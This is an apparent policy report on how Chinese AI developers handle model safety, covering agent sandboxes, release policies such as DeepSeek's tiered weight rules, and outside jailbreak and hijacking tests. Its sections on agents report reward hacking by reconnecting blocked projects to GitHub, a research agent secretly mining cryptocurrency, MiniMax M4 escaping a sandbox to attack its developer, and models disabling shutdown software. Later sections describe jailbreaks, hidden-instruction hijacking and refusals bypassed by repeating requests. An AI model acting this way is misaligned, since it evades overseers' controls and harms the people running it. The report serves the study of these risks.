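Z.ai has since become more open about its models' dangerous abilities. It gave no cyber results for GLM-5.2, but for GLM-5.3, released in the summer of 2026, it published scores on two tests of hacking skill, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The scores measure the model's hacking ability but don't show how Z.ai trained it to decline harmful requests.

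### Agents that cheat in training

Recent Chinese reports give more detail on reward hacking by agents. In a typical exercise, the developer gives an agent an old copy of a software project with a known bug and rewards it if the repaired code passes a set of tests. The agent can work out the repair itself or copy the published one from the project's history. Both earn the reward, so training reinforces copying too.

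In its report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba says its engineers removed the links between the practice projects and their public versions. But later in training, the agents began to reconnect the projects to GitHub, which hosts the originals, or to download the history with other tools. Alibaba then blocked such commands.

DeepSeek has built controls of this kind into the system that runs its agents. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that gives each agent a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can edit files and run programs. They treat the agents as untrustworthy and list several ways one may do damage, such as corrupting files or interfering with other parts of the system.

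Each task has its own network rules. In one example, the sandbox can reach the main library of Python software but not its JavaScript equivalent. The sandboxes can reach the servers that train the model only through a single gateway. Agents may set up subprojects and delegate permissions within them, but only permissions they hold themselves. DeepSeek studies cases of misbehaviour and adds restrictions aimed at them.

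The V4 report adds that the platform records every command and its result, so engineers can replay a whole session. They could inspect only a tiny part of these records by hand, because one unit of the platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. If one in 10,000 of those involved cheating, there would be 300 cases a day.

These controls affect what the model learns, because an agent that can't reach the published repair can't earn a reward for copying it. But they don't teach the model that copying is wrong, and DeepSeek's network rules don't apply when a customer runs the model on a computer with open internet access.

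Xiaomi, a phone maker that also trains large models, collected cases in which its model had cheated. As *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes, the company had the model review its faulty reasoning, rewrite the step where it went wrong and continue the task as specified. Xiaomi added these corrected examples to a training phase before the reward exercises and reports that the model's alignment improved. It also screens its exercises for loopholes, but *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the exercises Xiaomi published for this model leaked information through the project's history.

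Companies have a commercial reason for this work, since an agent that copies fixes doesn't get better at programming. The work also matters for loss of control. An agent that reconnects a project to GitHub after its developer cut the link is getting around a restriction to score, and one that switches off a grid's monitoring system to finish a maintenance job would be doing something similar.

*Let It Flow*, a technical report from a team linked to Alibaba, is probably the most direct account of training against loss of control that a Chinese company has published. It reports that a cloud firewall raised security alerts while the team was training an agent model called ROME. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no prompt had asked for either. The team then built training examples in which an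 agent meets a temptation or a trap during an ordinary task and completes the task without breaking any rules. ROME is, however, a research model and much smaller than Alibaba's flagships.

MiniMax has described comparable behaviour in a much stronger model. During tests and reward training, its M4 combined several software flaws to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure, according to Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax tightened its internal security as a result. The episode shows dangerous ability if testers had asked M4 to attack, but it was a loss-of-control incident if M4 attacked while pursuing some other goal.

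The table below covers only the documents listed in its last column. It omits ByteDance and Tencent because the evidence about them concerns their organisation and products more than their training methods.

| Developer | Safety training | Dangerous-capability results | Training against loss of control | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | detailed for R1, none described for V4 | none | limits on cheating by agents | R1 in Nature (2025), V4 and DSec (2026) |
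| Alibaba | detailed, on a small model | none | examples for a research agent | Qwen3Guard (2025), *Let It Flow* |
| Moonshot | automated attacks and a judge | refusal tests only | none | Kimi K2 (2025) |
| Z.ai | a test score only | cyber scores for GLM-5.3 | none | GLM-4.5 (2025), GLM-5.3 scores (2026) |
| MiniMax | some abilities restricted | cyber findings, in words | none, but tighter internal security | M4 announcement (2026) |

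### How many releases come with a safety result

These documents are exceptions. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6 percent). Only nine (1.1 percent) had such a result by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result that it could match to a specific model.

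The 3.6 percent figure makes the companies look worse than they are in one respect. It is based on an average of 95 releases per company, most of which can't have been major models. The brief history of Z.ai's main line in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* names only eight models from March 2021 to June 2026. Developers often release the same model in several sizes and formats, and few would write a new safety report for each. If each company had made ten major releases and all 31 results belonged to those, the share would be 34 percent, which would still be low.

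The figure is generous in another respect, because a single SafetyBench score would presumably count as a published result, just as R1's long supplement would. It therefore measures how often companies publish something, but is a poor measure of its quality.

Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after launch, and this timing doesn't depend on how many minor variants are in the total. The delay may be tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can still change the service, but it is much worse for an open-weight model, which people have already downloaded. R1's weights, for example, came out in January 2025 and its full safety report in September.

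A company may also test without publishing. The results of the official review, for example, stay with the company and the regulator. A person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post's Chow that DeepSeek has tested its models internally for "frontier risks" (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'*). One anonymous source can't establish how good those tests were, but some of the 813 releases without a disclosure were clearly tested.

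There seems to be no equivalent count for American developers. Chow contrasts Chinese firms with American ones, which publish the findings of their frontier-risk tests. This is broadly true of flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the share would be much lower if the count included every small American release, so comparing 3.6 percent with an assumed American figure near 100 percent would be misleading. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, offers a rougher comparison. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, and gave grades in the D range to Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba and to the American companies Meta and xAI.

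### Staff, hiring and research

CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Across the nine companies SemiAnalysis counts, that would be 45 to 90 people. The two have an interest in the matter because they are seeking support for a team that would audit training exercises inside these companies. They also have unusual access because many of their students work there. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers on capabilities and consider delays too costly.

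The estimate depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. ByteDance has reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed, its model-building division, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, according to TechNode. The department grew out of a global data team, and most of its known work is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. The team could improve safety a great deal by removing attack code from that data or writing example refusals, but it could also spend nearly all its time making the models more capable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter listed it in October 2026 as ByteDance's "new safety department", which describes only part of its work.

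In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) used vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba to compare the companies' interest in eight areas, from coding to wearable devices, but gave no count for safety. The Chinese postings required 1.6 years of experience on average, against 5.5 at American labs. If the few senior people work on capabilities, as CMLKevin and Sun report, safety probably falls to recent graduates, who are less able to delay a release.

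In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a model called SafeWork-R1 by starting from one of Alibaba's open models and rewarding safe reasoning as well as correct answers. It reported an average improvement of about 47 percent on safety benchmarks without a loss of general ability. Z.ai is investing in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) calls this a "billion-dollar" bet. Chinese developers therefore have access to safety training methods, often described in Chinese and tested on their own models. Outsiders can't see how much of this research is used in the products.

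Visitors to the labs have found very different attitudes. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a tour of about ten companies that its author made with other Western specialists in May 2026. Technicians at Moonshot told the group that AI safety research was "overrated" and that, with limited computing power, they had little reason to study the dangers of superintelligence. Yet a year earlier Moonshot had published one of the more careful Chinese accounts of refusal training. The remark and the report are consistent if the technicians regard harmful answers as an ordinary engineering problem and loss of control as a distant one.

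At another company, a developer who trained agents said the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. That team had written its own internal safety framework and drawn on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests AI agents, starting months before Chinese regulators issued their guidance on agents. China Chatbot points out that the companies were trying to impress their guests. This makes the admission about hacking more convincing than a general assurance of safety. China Chatbot's author had seen a similar problem while testing an agent in Tencent's WeChat app. While searching for information, the agent tried to get past the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China.

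## Safety policies and release decisions at Chinese developers

Chinese companies began making general safety promises in 2024, but at the end of 2025 Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba still had not published safety frameworks setting out when they would hold a model back. In December 2026 DeepSeek released detailed rules that make it harder for the company to publish the weights of its most capable models, though its own staff still decide how much risk is acceptable. Several Chinese developers also delayed or restricted releases in 2026, for reasons that are only partly clear.

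### Promises since 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with 16 companies as the first signatories. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the commitments as a way to get companies to identify red lines themselves and plan what to do when a model crosses one. It thinks such promises can build informal consensus in the industry but can't replace regulation.

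Each signatory also promised to publish its framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the American signatories did so, but Z.ai did not, and the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from the company in December 2025. The commitments are voluntary, so nobody could penalise Z.ai.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed separate commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT coordinates. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these contain no thresholds, so a company could learn from red-teaming that a model helps with attacks on power grids and still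 release it without breaking the commitments.

The industry restated and expanded these commitments at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, giving more attention to frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign this time, but that is weak evidence of indifference to safety, since its own policy of December 2026 goes further than any of the commitments.

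DeepSeek and Moonshot have both described red-teaming, one of the promised measures, in some detail. The companies have kept their promise of openness much less well, judging by SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China in international discussions of AI safety. Chinese institutions presented it in Paris in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the American and British government AI safety institutes. The network's members include CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It can bring experts together, but it has no legal power to inspect a model or block a release.

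### A Chinese framework with red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and tests AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since revised it as version 2.0. It sets the kind of thresholds that the industry commitments lack. Adoption by developers is voluntary.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

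In 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and its partners tested recent Chinese and American models against these lines in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. The testers couldn't rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

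The cyber result is now badly out of date, as the attack by MiniMax's M4 on its own developer's systems shows.

Under version 2.0, a red-line analysis covers the environment in which the model runs, the source of the threat, and the capability that would enable the harm. In the grid example, the environment might be a computer with hacking tools and internet access, the source might be a criminal gang, and the capability might be skill at breaking into industrial control systems. The same skill is less dangerous in a chatbot that can't run code. But a developer that publishes weights can't control who downloads them or what tools they connect, so it has to assume a capable attacker and a well-equipped machine.

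### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published on its website a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks". The document was gone the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on copies saved by users. The report gave no reason for the removal. Ma still treated the policy as current in a Global Times article on 8 December. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or reconsidering it, and the documents that accompany its next major model should show which.

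The policy covers four dangers:

- **Cyberattacks:** helping to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** making it easier to design, obtain or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuading or deceiving large populations or important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, until people can no longer steer the model, change it or shut it down.

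The list omits content control, so the policy differs greatly from the national standard. It closely resembles the four risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although the code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. "Systemic risk" is also a term from EU law. DeepSeek may have written the policy partly with European regulators and customers in mind.

For each danger, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction between ability and tendency is useful for assessing loss of control, but less useful for misuse of open weights, because an attacker can retrain a model that tends to refuse harmful requests.

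DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and the downloadable weights separately, so approval of one doesn't include the other. Before publishing any model, it tests the model without service-layer guardrails. This addresses the weakness it found in R1, which relied heavily on its filter to resist jailbreaks.

DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each danger area by comparing it with other developers' models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine its level. A model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking can therefore face the strictest conditions.

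| Level | The model's capability in one danger area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | equal to or above the frontier models | red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

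DeepSeek's policy requires it, at L2, to favour safeguards that still work after the weights are public and to consider releasing the model in stages (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

### One model's path through the policy

Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks. The strongest open-weight model solves 50 and the best closed model solves 80. DeepSeek's model solves 65, so it is at L2 for cyberattacks. In the other three areas it is weaker than existing open-weight models, so it is at L1 in those.

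The testers then ask the model for help with the grid attack. It gives useful instructions in 1 of 100 attempts with DeepSeek's filters on, and in 30 of 100 with them off. DeepSeek could reasonably approve the hosted service and withhold the weights.

If DeepSeek still wants to publish the weights, its staff write a red-line analysis. They estimate how severe and likely each harm is, and how uncertain those estimates are. They also record the marginal contribution, which is what this model adds to existing dangers, and the cumulative contribution, presumably the combined effect of successive releases. An attacker can already download a model that solves 50 of the tasks, so the marginal contribution depends on what the extra 15 that the new model solves make possible. The committee then approves or refuses the release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release,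 substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Suppose a later version solves 82 tasks and reaches L3. DeepSeek can publish its weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin below the red line. Say the red line is a model that can carry out the whole grid attack alone. The attack has ten steps, and this version completes each one 70 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack in about 3 percent of attempts (0.7^10). DeepSeek's staff might consider that a comfortable margin.

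Someone who downloads the weights could train the model further on hacking exercises. If that raised its success rate to 90 percent at each step, a ten-step attack would succeed in about 35 percent of attempts (0.9^10). The safety margin found in the original test could therefore disappear with some additional training, so a sound analysis would also test a retrained copy. News accounts of the policy describe tests without DeepSeek's filters, but none on a model retrained to attack or to stop refusing.

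### What DeepSeek decides for itself

DeepSeek decides how large the margin must be. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews, reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of top-level models. In the example, DeepSeek would choose the 100 tasks, set the red line and judge whether 3 percent was low enough, and outsiders might see only its conclusion.

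DeepSeek's new AI ethics committee makes the final decision on L2 and L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The company may invite outside experts when it sees a need. China's 2023 measures on reviewing scientific research also require ethics committees to have at least seven members, so DeepSeek's committee may also be intended to review research under those measures, although they require members from outside the institution.

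The teams that test models must be organisationally independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to dictate a test result. But both teams work for the same company, controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. If a committee of his employees refused to approve a flagship model, he could presumably overrule or replace them.

DeepSeek commits to publishing a model card with every release, which gives outsiders claims they can check. The card, a document describing the model, must list the danger areas covered, summarise the results of internal and external tests, and explain why the company decided to release the model. If a card described a model as far below the frontier in hacking and CAISI then found it level with the best American models, the error would be public. Few earlier Chinese releases came with anything comparable.

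The policy also adds a little information about safety training to the V4 report, which described no training on refusals. DeepSeek writes that it filters dangerous material out of its pre-training text and uses labelled examples and rewards to make the model itself safer. It gives no figures for V4 comparable to those it published for R1.

One of DeepSeek's safeguards for open weights looks weak. 程 reports that the licence and terms of use are supposed to cover each harm listed in the policy, but DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for any purpose. DeepSeek could add separate terms or change the licence, although neither would stop a criminal.

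### A yardstick that moves

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other developers have released. A good argument for this is that if a more dangerous model is already free to download, withholding a weaker one deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool while barely hindering attackers.

A model's level can fall without the model becoming any safer. The hypothetical model that solved 65 hacking tasks was at L2. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that solves 70 before DeepSeek has decided on release, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The least cautious developer in the world therefore sets the threshold for every developer that uses this rule. A weaker model can also add danger if it is cheaper to run or easier to retrain than a stronger one already published.

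The level can also understate danger when the whole field advances. If DeepSeek's models stay several months behind the frontier, they will seldom reach L3, however capable they become. An L2 model in 2028 could be better at hacking than any L3 model today. It would still need a red-line analysis, but the explicit requirement for a safety margin applies only to L3. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring the margin for any model above a set level of ability.

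The levels also apply only to the hosted service and published weights, so a model that DeepSeek uses internally needs no release approval. China's rules for public chatbots have the same gap. The policy does provide for assessments during training, and if a safety score falls unexpectedly, the company is supposed to find the cause and adjust the data or the training method. DeepSeek also promises to protect the weights from theft.

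Companies elsewhere also write their own rules, and 刘 questions whether any of them will follow those rules when safety conflicts with profit. The best evidence that a company will do so is what it has given up for safety. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have led to a comparable decision.

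### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

Chinese developers had begun to hold back releases before DeepSeek published its policy. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Z.ai had tested the model's hacking skill, so concern about misuse is a plausible motive. Two weeks can be enough time to run serious tests or to warn software makers about flaws the model has found.

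The delay would be better evidence if Z.ai had announced beforehand which evaluation result would make it cancel the release. Because it didn't, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation could have changed the decision. The delay is also good for business, since customers can use the new model only through Z.ai for two weeks. Safety still seems more likely to be the main reason, because a company mainly interested in revenue would have kept the weights private for longer.

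MiniMax went further with M4. Ma reports that it removed or limited some capabilities in the public version and offers them only to a small group of "compliant domestic research institutions". In MiniMax's tests, the model had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly reported attacks, and had found and repaired many previously unknown, serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Such results give a developer an obvious safety reason to be careful, because repairing a flaw takes largely the same skills as exploiting it.

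But safety alone doesn't explain why the institutions must be Chinese. The condition excludes even a trustworthy German software foundation that could use M4 to repair its code. It makes more sense if MiniMax expects Chinese regulators to object to exporting such capabilities, or wants to show the government that the company is useful. Foreign users would also be harder to vet. MiniMax may be keeping the weights closed for commercial reasons, since a company that has just sold shares in Hong Kong has good reason to charge for its best model. Safety, government relations and commerce probably all contributed to M4's restrictions, but MiniMax has published too little to rank them.

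Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open-weight releases safer, according to 观察者网. This is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user can remove refusals by retraining on a modest number of examples, while teaching a model a skill it lacks takes much more work. But it may also make the model a worse product, since hacking and ordinary programming draw on much of the same knowledge. Concern about misuse or pressure from regulators therefore explains the decision better than commercial interest does, provided the companies carry it out and publish the results.

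Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed looks more commercial. In early December 2026 it published the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model, and giving away small models while selling access to the best one is a common business strategy. Whatever the motive, the decision also keeps the most dangerous weights private.

Moonshot has also disclosed new restrictions against misuse, but Ma mentions them only in passing. Ma's article appeared in a state-run newspaper and defends Chinese open models against American criticism, which gives Ma a reason to present these decisions as responsible. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that the decisions amount to stricter thresholds for frontier systems, not a retreat from open release. That fits DeepSeek's policy well but fits Alibaba less well, because the company hasn't published a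 safety threshold that Qwen4-Max failed to meet.

### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known comparison of AI developers' safety practices. The institute's staff collect evidence on more than thirty indicators, mostly from public documents, and invite the companies to fill in a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades each company from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI more capable than people), governance, and information sharing.

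In the July 2025 edition, Zhipu and DeepSeek both received an F, while the top grade was Anthropic's C+. By December the two Chinese developers had risen to the D range, well below the best American developers but about level with the weakest.

The main objection to the index is that it largely measures disclosure. A company that tests its models thoroughly but keeps the results private gets little credit for the testing, and the areas covering frameworks and information sharing almost necessarily reward publication. The institute acknowledged in the July edition that voluntary self-governance and information sharing are less established in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates some of what American companies do voluntarily.

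Chinese companies may also have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Experts cited by Digitimes said the authorities' wariness about AI threats leads companies to be discreet so as not to undermine market confidence. Sarah Sun, head of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said American developers publish risk reports partly because it helps them raise money. If so, American developers would publish more evidence than Chinese ones from the same amount of testing.

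This objection weakens the index as a measure of how safe the models are, but the grades still have some meaning. The section on current harms draws on outside safety benchmarks, which don't depend on what a company chooses to publish. Disclosure also matters in its own right, particularly for open weights, because people who run a downloaded model need to know which dangers its developer found. It also lets outsiders notice when a company abandons a test. DeepSeek's policy could raise the company's grade for safety frameworks before any of its models change, but if the document returns to the website, it would also give outsiders a written promise to hold the company to.

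## What outside tests of Chinese models have found

American, British and Chinese testers have all found that a determined user can get past the safeguards in Chinese models. When they also tested American models, those usually refused far more. But tests of models working as agents show no clear gap between the two countries. DeepSeek's models sometimes disable software meant to shut them down, and so do several American models. Most published results concern DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. MiniMax M4 and Qwen4-Max are too new for outsiders to have published much about their safeguards.

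### DeepSeek's safeguards against misuse

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. One test used a common jailbreak to see whether the models would answer openly malicious requests. R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94 percent of them. The American reference models answered 8 percent.

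CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. If a grid operator used such an agent to sort maintenance requests, an attacker might be able to hijack it just by sending an email.

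Part of the gap in the jailbreak test may come from filters. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights without the developer's filter. That filter had stopped most jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own tests of R1, so someone using DeepSeek's website might have seen results much closer to those of the American models.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, a result that concerns content control rather than misuse.

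The US government has a stake in these results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced them by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a reason to check CAISI's findings against other testers' results, but a slightly unfair choice of questions would not explain a gap as wide as 94 to 8 percent.

CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), provides some evidence on refusals. The institute ran V4 Pro through a host other than DeepSeek and gave it five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. The model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code. Repeating the request a few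 times got past these refusals.

Inconsistent refusals offer little protection. If a model refuses a request 60 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks five times will get help at least once about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.6^5). Repeated attempts can also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

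Two other groups also found weaknesses in V4 Pro. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI called the model's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. Neo Research, a testing lab in Singapore, found that V4 Pro still fell for a well-known three-year-old jailbreak. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted the same prompt. Evidently, some Chinese developers had trained models to withstand at least the familiar attacks before DeepSeek had.

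### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better than the earlier DeepSeek models when CAISI tested it in the summer of 2026. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even a successful one might not have helped an attacker much.

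Thirty requests is a small sample, so a model could refuse all of them and still comply with nearly 10 percent of similar requests in the long run. But chance could not plausibly explain the gap between GLM-5.2's result and the 94 percent that CAISI found for R1-0528.

GLM-5.2 also resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI used in its final test. CAISI had first tried 31 attacks and picked the best for each combination of model, malicious task and route, such as an email or a calendar entry. It then ran software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not for as long as the closed American models.

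The exploit-building tasks had shown that it was weak at refusing requests that didn't mention a crime. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found the same weakness with its own tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or its dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test with it.

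That is one of the largest gaps between a Chinese and an American model in any of these tests. Not all of it reflects well on Anthropic, because a model that refuses nearly everything is also of little use to defenders. A fair test of safeguards would also count the legitimate requests each model refused.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, before the weights were public, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the test, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network.

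The network test has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for an average of 20.

The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

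The institutes switched off the American models' filters for this test to measure ability, so it doesn't show whether the public versions would have refused. Together with SaferAI's result, though, it suggests that Chinese open models are somewhat worse at hacking but have much weaker refusals. A criminal may therefore prefer them to stronger models that refuse. UK AISI estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

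Moonshot has since tightened its policy to limit Kimi's help with offensive cyber work, according to a report carried in late October by Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The joint test's results may no longer apply to Moonshot's own service, but people who downloaded K3 in July still have that version.

### Chinese tests of misuse

CAICT tested 15 open-weight coding models in July 2025. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

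According to AI Safety in China's summary of the fuller results, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose and refused less than 40 percent of more advanced prompt attacks.

CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. Eleven models were medium or high risk, and Z.ai and DeepSeek supplied only six models between them, so at least five of the eleven must have been Alibaba's, though customers can't tell which ones.

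CAICT needs the companies in its industry alliance to keep taking part, which may explain the anonymity. That need also makes the poor ratings more believable. But CAICT included no American models, so its results can't show whether Chinese coding models were worse than others in mid-2025.

For the 2026 round, companies could register their models for tests in June and July and receive certificates afterwards. Because a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, the certificates will be better evidence about the companies that took part than about the industry as a whole.

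Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most detailed Chinese test of a single model. DeepSeek commissioned it, and Concordia AI published it in November. The testers compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with three other models: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They concluded that V4 Pro had become much safer since April but was still weak against deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards.

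V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help a novice solve problems in a laboratory. In all five areas Concordia AI tested, its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the strongest open-weight model. Under the release policy DeepSeek published a week later, such a model would be at L1, the lowest level.

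Concordia AI then attacked V4 Pro with jailbreaks that adapt to its responses. Safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails around the model raised its robustness by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. These gains are probably the best available measure of how much protection a user loses by downloading the weights and running them without filters. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

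### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks frontier models over time. It uses benchmark tests to score each model on dangerous ability and on safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index for areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

An index of this kind can rise even as safeguards improve. A simplified version might multiply a model's ability score by the share of safety tests it fails. A model with an ability score of 40 that fails half the tests would have an index of 20. A successor with an ability score of 70 that fails 40 percent would have an index of 28.

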